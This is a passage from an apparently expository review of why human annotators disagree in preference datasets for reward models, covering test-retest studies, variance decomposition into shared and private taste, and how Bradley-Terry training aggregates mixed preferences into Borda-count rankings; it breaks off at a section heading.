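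| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a sum written in garbled text | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to suggest ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, for an unrelated problem in algebra | 14% | 24% |

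Length is the most common cause in both datasets. The two zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests, and these produce more disputes about safety and refusals. A developer with a different mix of prompts should therefore expect different frequencies.

The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2, so items had about 1.6 causes on average. All but one of the 20 figures are even, as they would be if each were a percentage of 50 items. If so, "errors" applied to seven MultiPref items and 12 HelpSteer2 items. With samples that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26% in MultiPref and from 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

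The three authors agreed moderately well on the causes of disagreement. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. Sandri and colleagues' linguists reached almost the same kappa when they assigned causes to disagreements about offensive tweets. But agreement between assessors shows only that they read an item the same way. All three could see a 356-word response beside a 53-word one, conclude that length caused the split, and be wrong about why the annotators disagreed.

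### Whether most of the disagreement is free of error

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. They infer that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. This conclusion doesn't follow, largely because of what they count in each category.

The category "errors" refers to faults in the responses, such as made-up facts or garbled text. Zhang and colleagues explain that annotators can overlook these faults or disagree about how much they matter. In the rice item, one annotator missed the four-hour figure and another saw it but valued the detail more. Both cases would fall under "errors", although only the first annotator made a mistake about the facts. There is no category for annotators who clicked the wrong button, misread the prompt or guessed. The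 14% and 24% therefore do not estimate how often annotators were wrong, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

The inference is weaker still because length and a mistake can both influence the same disagreement. An assessor would probably file the rice item under both verbosity and errors, so it would count towards the 75% even though correcting one misclick reverses the vote.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompt and the responses, without asking the annotators, so most misclicks would have gone unnoticed, as with Sandri and colleagues' tweets. They also classified only items on which annotators diverged. Pairs on which everybody agrees often differ in length as well, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether a difference in length makes disagreement more likely or is simply common in all pairs.

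The study shows that a developer can't assume dissenting labels are noise. For most items, the assessors could name something on which sensible people might differ, and they usually agreed on what it was. That is a good reason to stop discarding minority labels automatically, particularly since the reward models Zhang and colleagues tested favored one response about as decisively on diverging items as on others. The study doesn't show how many of the labels the annotators would stand by.

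MultiPref's annotators also judged each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule to these judgements that names a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Applied to an annotator's own judgements, the rule contradicted that annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Applied to the average judgements of the other annotators on the same pairs, it contradicted the choice in 28.8%. Using a single other annotator's judgements raised the rate about as much.

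The rule doesn't allow trade-offs between criteria, so differences in how much annotators value truthfulness or helpfulness can't explain this result. The annotators must have differed in how they judged the individual criteria.

If two annotators differ on truthfulness, one of them may well have missed a false statement, whereas a difference on helpfulness is easier to attribute to taste or to a different idea of what the user wanted. Annotators may also have picked a favorite and then filled in the criteria to match, which would make the 0.6% look better than it should, and the separate judgements would add little to the overall choice.

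### The same items in two formats

Some pairs may divide annotators however they are asked about them. Disagreement may also depend on who the annotators are or how the question is put. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared these explanations by collecting several sets of labels on the same 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness.

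The study's annotators were 33 graduate students in computer science, and two of them judged each item. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, picked one or neither, and marked the difference as small or large. The same students did both tasks on the same items, at different times and with the items in a new order. They judged "quality," which the instructions left undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

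Neither rating responses nor comparing them directly produced clearly better agreement between annotators. The weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for direct comparisons. Two annotators chose the same response, or both chose neither, on 59% of items when they compared responses directly and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the annotators' preferences from the ratings.

However, the annotators disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart, which happened in 10% of cases for ratings and 13% for comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by 25%, compared with about 11% expected by chance. The correlation between the amount of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty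 depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

Part of this gap comes from how disagreement was measured. A strict annotator can rate a response three points lower than a lenient annotator does. The item then counts as ambiguous in the rating format, even if both annotators agree on which response is better.

If two annotators have a settled difference in taste, such as one liking detail and the other brevity, it should show up whichever way the researchers ask. But most of the sharp disagreements did not reappear when the format changed. Either the format changed what annotators paid attention to, as Dsouza and Kovatchev think, or many of the disagreements were passing ones that might have vanished even if the students had repeated the same task. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody did the same task twice.

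Some of the disagreement may be plain inconsistency. Annotators reversed their own preference on 12% of items when the format changed, not far below the rate at which two annotators picked opposite responses within one format (19% of items in the direct comparisons and 14% in the ratings). These reversals don't show that the other labels were errors, but they make it hard to attribute every split between two annotators to a difference in values.

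Collecting more labels didn't settle the disputed items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the labels from both formats, overall agreement stayed about the same, and agreement on the ambiguous items rose only to roughly chance level. Dropping those items raised kappa to about 0.7, which they took as confirmation that the data were sound. But removing the items with the sharpest disagreements will raise agreement whether those disagreements came from careless labeling or from real differences in judgment.

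Their evidence about the choice of annotators is narrow because they compared people with language models, not different groups of people with each other. The models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers inferred most of their preferences from how predictable the two responses were to each model. The overlap between the items that divided the models and those that divided the students was less than 7%. This is a reason not to use such models to predict where people will disagree, but it doesn't show whether nurses would split on different items from students.

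### How annotators read before they choose

An annotator who skimmed and one who weighed both responses carefully may give the same label. To see the difference, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read it, and recorded which words each person uncovered, for how long and in what order. They recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge ten items each, so that three people judged each of 1,000 items from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

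In a study by De Langis and colleagues, annotators often stopped reading before the end of a response, and they skipped more of the response they rejected than of the one they chose. They went back to some part of the item in 54% of their judgements, most often to the response they ended up choosing. The researchers suggest this was usually a final check. In about 18% of judgements, annotators went back and forth between the two responses at least once, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indecision.

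They then compared annotators who agreed with annotators who did not:

| Reading behavior | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Went back to reread | More common | Less common |
| Moved back and forth between the responses | Less common | More common |
| Average number of moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
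| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

People who disagreed read about the same share of the words as those who agreed and took slightly longer over them, which suggests that careless skimming did not cause most disagreements. The back-and-forth movement also suggests that many were undecided, so some of their labels may be closer to non-attitudes than to mistakes or firm preferences.

This is weak evidence about any single label, since the differences are small and averaged over thousands of judgements. The researchers had also discarded judgements in which people read less than 10% of the text, which would have included some of the most careless. And the share of words read doesn't show whether an annotator saw the words that mattered. Someone who reads all but the last two lines of response B will still miss the four-hour figure if it appears there. De Langis and colleagues note that skipped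 endings could lead annotators to overlook relevant information, and suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses.

The researchers also propose flagging unusually fast readers as possibly careless, and annotators who reread a lot as possibly unsure. Flagging rereaders is doubtful, because rereading was associated with higher agreement in their own data. Back-and-forth movement would be a better sign of indecision, but the item may have caused it, since close or confusing responses would make anyone hesitate. They acknowledge that mouse tracking also slows people down and may change how they read.

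### Psychiatrists who apply different standards

If disagreement came mainly from a lack of knowledge or care, experts should agree more than paid members of the public. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model answers to invented mental health messages. After practicing together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used a detailed rubric to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, potential harm, and how clearly the answer stated the limits of what an AI can do.

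Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to messages involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

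Agreement was lowest on the factor about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Expert A gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews after the ratings, Expert C said an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help and not pose as therapy. Both applied their rules consistently, so the low agreement doesn't look like carelessness.

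Jafari and colleagues found similar differences in the psychiatrists' wider outlooks. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Expert B cared most about whether an answer would encourage someone to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail to do so. Expert C put the most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. The researchers conclude that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three experts holds, and that further discussion wouldn't help unless someone gave up their approach.

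The interviews are better evidence about causes than an outsider's guess, but the psychiatrists explained their ratings afterward, and people can construct a tidy account of what they did. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scale in two opposite ways: in their methods, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in their results, a high harm score means more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, which fits the picture of a demanding critic only if high means harmful. The finding about the limits of AI doesn't depend on the direction of the scale.

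Some of the disagreement also arose because the psychiatrists didn't know who the user was. Expert B pointed out that the same answer could suit one patient and harm another, and that each psychiatrist had to imagine the recipient. As with the two pizza essays, this problem would arise even if the three shared a clinical outlook.

Annotators who apply different standards on a rating scale can still prefer the same response. If Expert C gives nearly every answer a 2, Expert C has no reason to prefer either response on this factor in most pairs, while Expert A often does. Direct comparisons remove disagreement caused by one person being stricter overall, but not disagreement caused by people looking for different things. A rubric that required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI would probably have settled this dispute, at least in the ratings.

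### Experts who can't fully state their criteria

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that experts' stated criteria can be a poor guide to how they judge. They studied nine experts, three language technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples.

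The researchers adjusted a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores, first using only the expert's background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and helped one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that the questionnaire, which came after the scoring, captured rationalizations. Either would limit what a project can learn by asking annotators to explain themselves. But a small model may be bad at using written criteria, and the study tried only one model and one method for adjusting it with them.

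On average, the model matched the experts' scores for technical validity, market size and specificity about a third of the time or slightly more, but it matched their scores for competitive advantage, need and innovativeness less than 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each quality depends on outside knowledge and values. Market size fits this explanation badly, since elsewhere they list it among the qualities that call for outside knowledge and personal judgement. The figures are also only indirect evidence about the causes of disagreement, because they measure how well a model imitates each expert, not how much the experts disagreed with each other.

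When the researchers asked the experts to rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by one point and 25% went down by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, but the shares are exactly three, three and two eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. No score moved by more than one point, as we would expect from experts who have a rough opinion of a proposal but no exact score in mind. Two such experts can easily end up a point apart even if neither made a mistake and both used the same standard.

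## What the labels alone can and cannot reveal

Preference datasets usually record each annotator's answer to an item only once. A single answer doesn't show whether the annotator would give it again, so very different groups of annotators can produce the same split of answers.

### Three groups behind one split

Suppose a very large group of annotators chooses between responses A and B for one item, with one label each, and 60% choose A. At least three kinds of group could produce this result. In an undecided group, everyone leans slightly towards A, with a 60% chance of picking it, and might answer differently tomorrow. In a divided group, 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B. In a careless group, 62.5% favor A and 37.5% favor B, but everyone clicks the response they don't favor 10% of the time. A then gets 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 60% of the labels.

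In the divided group, the labels for B are all sincere. In the careless group, about one in six of them is a slip by someone who favors A. In the undecided group, nobody holds a minority view. Recruiting more annotators won't show which group a project has, because in all three groups each new annotator has a 60% chance of choosing A.

Asking the same people again does help. If an annotator's answers on two occasions are independent, the chance that they match is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). For the whole group, with E standing for the average over annotators, this becomes:

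P(same answer twice) = 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)]

The same average also splits the variance of the labels, a standard measure of spread. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, in all three groups, and it always has two parts:

0.24 = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E[p(1 − p)] is occasion noise, which measures how much each annotator's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Var(p) is stable difference, which measures how much p varies between annotators.

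| Group | Same answer twice | Occasion noise | Stable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: everyone has p = 0.6 | 52% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Divided: 60% always A, 40% always B | 100% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Careless: 62.5% favor A, 37.5% favor B, 10% slips | 82% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Two answers per person still don't show whether occasion noise comes from mistakes or non-attitudes. In a hypothetical fourth group, 42% always pick A, 22% always pick B, and 36% have no preference and flip a coin. This group also gives A 60% of the labels and repeats itself 82% of the time, so its variance splits exactly as the careless group's does, but its noise comes entirely from non-attitudes. The two groups differ clearly only after more repeats. Over four occasions, 4.9% of the careless group would split their answers two and two, compared with 13.5% of the fourth group.

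All of this assumes that the occasions are independent. An annotator who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are. AI judges can show the same effect when a service returns stored answers instead of new ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models were asked to score the same responses repeatedly, but the service relaying the requests at first returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand noticed only because the records included an identifier for each response. Without those identifiers, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

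### Shared taste, private taste and inconsistency

The same accounting works for a whole table of ratings, in which many annotators rate many items on several occasions:

rating = overall average + item effect + annotator effect + interaction + residual

The item effect is large if everyone rates some responses higher than others. The annotator effect reflects general strictness, as with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2. The interaction is what an annotator adds or subtracts for a particular item, beyond their usual strictness and the item's usual score. The residual is whatever changes when the same annotator rates the same item again.

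Suppose one annotator gives a short answer 5 and a long answer 3, while another gives them 3 and 5. Both answers and both annotators average 4, so the item and annotator effects are zero, and every rating is one point away from the predicted 4. The two people may have opposite tastes, which is an interaction, or they may have been guessing, which belongs in the residual. If they give the same ratings next week, taste is the better explanation. With only one round of ratings, each annotator's rating of each answer is a single number that combines the interaction and the residual, and no calculation can separate them. For this reason, Anand had every AI judge score each response three times.

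Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized a similar division in their book *Noise* (2021). strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each of their three types. Level noise, which corresponds to the annotator effect, appears when some judges give harsher sentences than others. Pattern noise, the interaction, appears when underwriters disagree about the price of a specific policy. Occasion noise, the residual, appears when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

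The word "noise" can mislead when applied to preferences. Sibony, interviewed in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, defines noise as "unwanted variability in professional judgments" and stresses the word "unwanted". If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. But an annotator's taste for short answers would also count as pattern noise, and there is no reason to remove it when the goal is to learn what people like.

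*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework to labels used for testing AI systems. Annotators judged, for example, whether the sentence "He drinks milk" is plausible. Each annotator labelled a prompt at most once, so the audit could not isolate occasion noise. Its preferred measure of pattern noise is also unreliable. Kejriwal and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the labels on each prompt, and then the standard deviation of those figures. The result is zero if everyone agrees, as intended, but also if annotators split 60–40 on every prompt, because every prompt then has the same standard deviation, 0.49.

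Psychologists who study beauty have had more success separating shared taste from private taste. Hönekopp's *Once more* (2006) argued that other researchers had overstated how much people agree about attractive faces because they misread a common statistic, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even if any two raters agree very little. Three experiments suggested that private taste influences judgements of faces about as much as shared taste does.

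Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract art. They had 95 women rate 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks from 1 to 7, then again a week later. Alpha was 0.92 for the artworks, although any two participants' ratings correlated at only about 0.2. About half of the participants rated by their own taste, and the variance in their ratings split as follows.

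| Source of variance | Interpretation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Interaction of annotator and item | Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Annotator | General generosity, or real enthusiasm | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Residual | Inconsistency | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Differences between the two sessions account for the remaining 1–2%. Excluding the annotator effect, private taste makes up about three quarters of all taste in art and a little over a third in faces. With a single session, the interaction and the residual for faces would have merged into one figure of 43.9%, and Leder and colleagues could not have told how much of it was private taste and how much was inconsistency.

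These shares don't carry over to other material. Leder and colleagues chose images that varied widely in appeal, because Hönekopp had argued that a uniform set can make private taste look more important than it is. In preference data, pairs of similarly good responses would have the same effect. The shares also depend on the question asked. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, found that shared variance was larger for simple judgements of faces, such as masculinity, and private variance was larger for complex ones, such as trustworthiness. Another version of the paper reports that yes-or-no answers also produced more shared variance.

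### Preference or irrationality

Repeated labels show the response an annotator usually picks, which may not be the one they prefer. Some annotators in the careless group pick A nine times in ten. Their labels would look the same whether they prefer A and slip one time in ten or prefer B and click the wrong response nine times in ten. We favor the first explanation only because we assume that people usually choose what they prefer, and that assumption doesn't come from the labels.

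Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They show that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

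The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Take an annotator who always picks the longer answer. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The annotator wants nothing and picks the longer answer regardless.
- The annotator wants to make exactly the choices they make, and never errs.
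- The annotator wants to avoid exactly the choices they make, and always errs.

The absurd explanations are short because every correct explanation already contains the behavior: running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. A program that has the behavior needs only a few more lines to produce any of the absurd explanations, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than they are.

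We can't even tell a preference from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of an annotator's behavior. If we take the true account of the annotator, reverse all their preferences, and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behavior stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

These results depend on a programming language that can express such steps briefly, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in this sense. They argue, but don't prove, that the true account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because a realistic account must specify each bias's strength and where it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the argument about reversed preferences doesn't depend on the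 true account being more complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or what counts as reasonable behavior, that observation can't supply. The Bradley-Terry model makes one when it assumes that people choose the response they value more at least half the time. This rules out an annotator who mistakenly picks the response they value less nine times in ten. The model also treats all mistakes as random, so a mistake that an annotator makes every time is counted as a preference. The reflection standard adds the assumption that a choice someone withdraws after learning a relevant fact was not what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply trusting people's own judgments of their rationality, because those can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

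Some accusations of error can still be justified despite the theorem. People often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that make this agreement possible. One such assumption is that few people want wrong advice about food poisoning, which is enough for us to say that the annotator who overlooked the four-hour figure made an error.

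### What one reward model learns from a mixed group

Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's labels, without identifying the annotators in its input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention, or which of two criteria the annotator was applying. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

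Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the response in each row beats the one in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to both B and C. If the project had compared only A and B, A would have won. Adding C, which every annotator ranks below B, moves B ahead of A.

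Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden influences add independent noise from the same distribution to the value of every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average value. Ordinary training therefore gets the order right when the variation in preference labels is noise of this kind, but it can get the order wrong when the variation comes from people who want different things.

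Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each lose 1 point of value when the chatbot includes the information, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Including it then produces an average gain of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points per user. But 80% of the labels go against including it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

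Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns from comparisons alone will get the order of average values wrong for some population, even with unlimited labels. This happens because a student who gains 10 points from the grant information and one who gains a tenth of a point give the same label. Strength ratings such as "much better" add some information, but one annotator's "much" may be another's "slightly". Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that a developer should always maximize the average, since that can let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

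They also propose reward models that give each response a spread of scores, which can reveal hidden context. But their definition of hidden context includes noisy decisions as well as differing tastes, so a wide spread could come from either.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. In the example above, the 60% who rank the responses A, B, C could claim to prefer C to B. B would then beat C only 40% of the time, its average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. An annotator would need to know a lot about the other labels to plan this, so it is probably rare in paid annotation. But such a label would misreport the annotator's preference, and the annotator could give it every time.

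### Mistakes that repeat

Honest mistakes can be as consistent as legitimate disagreement. An annotator who believes that cooked rice can safely stand on the counter for four hours will pick response B every time, and so will one who knows the figure is wrong but values the detail. Both have p = 1, so the variance split counts both as stable difference.

The other half of Leder and colleagues' participants, who were asked to ignore their own taste and rate each image as people in general would, give an idea of how large this problem could be. For abstract art, the interaction still accounted for 38.2% of the variance in their ratings, compared with 46.5% among participants who rated by their own taste. They disagreed consistently, a week apart, about how much other people like particular pictures. That question has a correct answer, so two people who gave the same picture very different ratings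 could not both be nearly right. Their average ratings of the artworks were not very accurate either, correlating at 0.64 with those of the participants who rated by their own taste, compared with 0.98 for faces. Annotators who have to guess what a chatbot's customers want are in a similar position, and their wrong guesses may be as stable as their tastes.

More repeats don't solve this and may make a project overconfident. Suppose the 37.5% of the careless group who favor B do so only because they believe the four-hour figure. Every label for B is then an error, either a slip or the result of a false belief. But occasion noise is still 0.09 and stable difference 0.15, and both would stay the same if the annotators judged the item a hundred times. To find the mistake, someone has to ask those annotators why they chose B.

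## Asking the same annotator twice

If the rice item came up again, the annotator who clicked B by mistake would probably choose A, while the one who likes short answers would choose A both times. The test-retest method relies on this difference by showing annotators some items they have already judged and measuring how often they give the same answer. Harvey and colleagues distinguish a measurement's reliability, meaning whether it comes out the same again, from its validity, meaning whether it is correct, and repeating an item tests only reliability.

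### Setting up a repeat

Projects usually mix the repeated items into later work without pointing them out. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much preference data doesn't record genuine preferences, recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and, if possible, in another session. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels costs $250.

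Repeating 15 to 20 items gives only a rough estimate of one annotator's consistency, though some consider it enough. An annotator who gives the same answer 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90% on 20 items. One person's score is therefore a poor basis for dismissing them, but the combined score for a large group would be fairly precise.

The project should also swap the order of the two responses on half of the repeats. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order never changes, but will contradict every earlier label when the order is swapped. Keeping the original order on the other half lets the project separate the effect of position from the effect of time.

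In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, then each saw three of their pairs again in reverse order. On a five-point scale, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and never changed a rating by more than one point. But as few as 12 items separated the two showings, so some annotators may have remembered their answers. Judging similarity also doesn't require weighing accuracy against detail.

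A longer delay reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for annotators' standards to change. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) describes one study that compared gaps of a week, two weeks and a month, and another that compared gaps from a few minutes to a few days. In both studies, consistency fell as the gap grew. Fading memory and changing standards would each produce that pattern.

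For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) interviewed two annotators who had scored the same texts twice, four months apart. Both recognized some of the texts, but neither remembered their scores. One suspected that after several opinionated texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next ones differently. An annotator can therefore change an answer because of the neighboring items, without being careless either time.

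Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that repeats cost money and lengthen the work, which makes annotators more tired and careless. Amidei instead proposes having each annotator compare three responses in pairs and checking the answers for preference cycles, which needs no second session. But when annotators can't record ties, six of the eight possible sets of answers contain no cycle, so someone choosing at random passes 75% of the time. Allowing ties lowers that to 48%. Amidei also considers the check less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which most preference projects ask about, because an annotator may reasonably attend to different features in different pairs.

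### How often annotators contradict themselves

Few researchers have annotators label the same items twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which held more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported such a test. More than half were about machine translation. Most repeated the items within the same session, and 15 gave too little information to work out the delay between labels.

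They then ran their own test on four tasks of 50 items each. Sixteen annotators, recruited through Prolific, labelled everything twice, two weeks apart. Overall, the annotators gave a different answer the second time on about 26% of items.

| Task | Two annotators agreed | One annotator agreed with their earlier answer | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
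| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The last column is the rate at which annotators contradicted themselves divided by the rate at which they contradicted each other. Overall, that is 25.8% divided by 33.3%, or about 77%. If the two occasions were independent, this ratio is the share of the variance that is occasion noise, and stable differences between people account for only about a quarter of the disagreement. If annotators remembered some of their earlier answers, the true share of noise would be higher.

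Annotators are probably more consistent on ordinary items than these figures suggest, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on. But the inconsistency can't be due to just a few careless people, since every annotator's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two kinds of agreement together:

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
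|---|---|---|
| Each repeats their own answers | Different perspectives | A straightforward item |
| Each changes their own answers | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation | Systematic error, or a change in society's values |

To test the scheme, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward from the text alone. Their classifications did not predict how consistent the annotators had been, and Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate the scheme. But it was a weak test, because the two researchers often disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.47 for items about whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.02 for items about what expressions refer to.

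Even if the scheme works, it has two problems with preference data. It does not distinguish ambiguous prompts from careless annotators, and it would count a mistake that an annotator makes every time as a different perspective.

Preferences between chatbot responses are no steadier. In the three-day repeat from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants preferred the same response 68% of the time, counting slight and strong preferences together. That is the rate we would expect if every participant had a favorite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time on both occasions. The participants were judging answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so uncertainty about what another user wanted can't explain the changes.

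In response, the researchers kept only the 291 judgements marked "much better", out of 673 that expressed a preference. This removes many near-random labels, but about a quarter of the strong preferences had also changed when annotators were asked again. It also discards mild preferences that were real.

### Contested items look less contested the second time

In the Estonian study, three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. The researchers had picked 220 of these because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

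One annotator's new scores correlated with their original ones at only 0.58, and the other's at only 0.42. Although the rescored texts had been selected for being divisive, the two annotators' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, slightly above the 0.63 they had reached across all 1,000 texts in the first round.

Part of this is regression to the mean. The largest disagreements in any dataset will include many texts on which an annotator slipped or was in an unusual frame of mind, which rarely happens twice on the same text. Agreement on these texts will usually rise on a second pass even if nobody thinks harder about them. A project that re-asks disputed items should also re-ask undisputed ones for comparison, as Gailit and colleagues did with 30 texts. The scores on those 30 also changed, mostly by 25 points or less.

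An annotator can also be consistent on one part of a judgement and inconsistent on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment a function, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries matched fairly well (kappas from 0.47 to 0.73), but the functions matched poorly (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

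This is one person's reading of three texts, but something similar could easily happen with preferences. An annotator might notice the four-hour figure every time and still change their mind about how much it matters. A project that asks about accuracy and preference separately could measure how consistently annotators answer each question.

Language models label much more consistently than people when asked again. GPT-5 scored the Estonian texts three times, and its runs correlated at about 0.98. But it often rated news stories as highly subjective because they quoted other people's opinions, which the human annotators apparently understood as reporting. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a model produced supposedly human data, but they would be risky evidence against any individual, since some people hold firm views.

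### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

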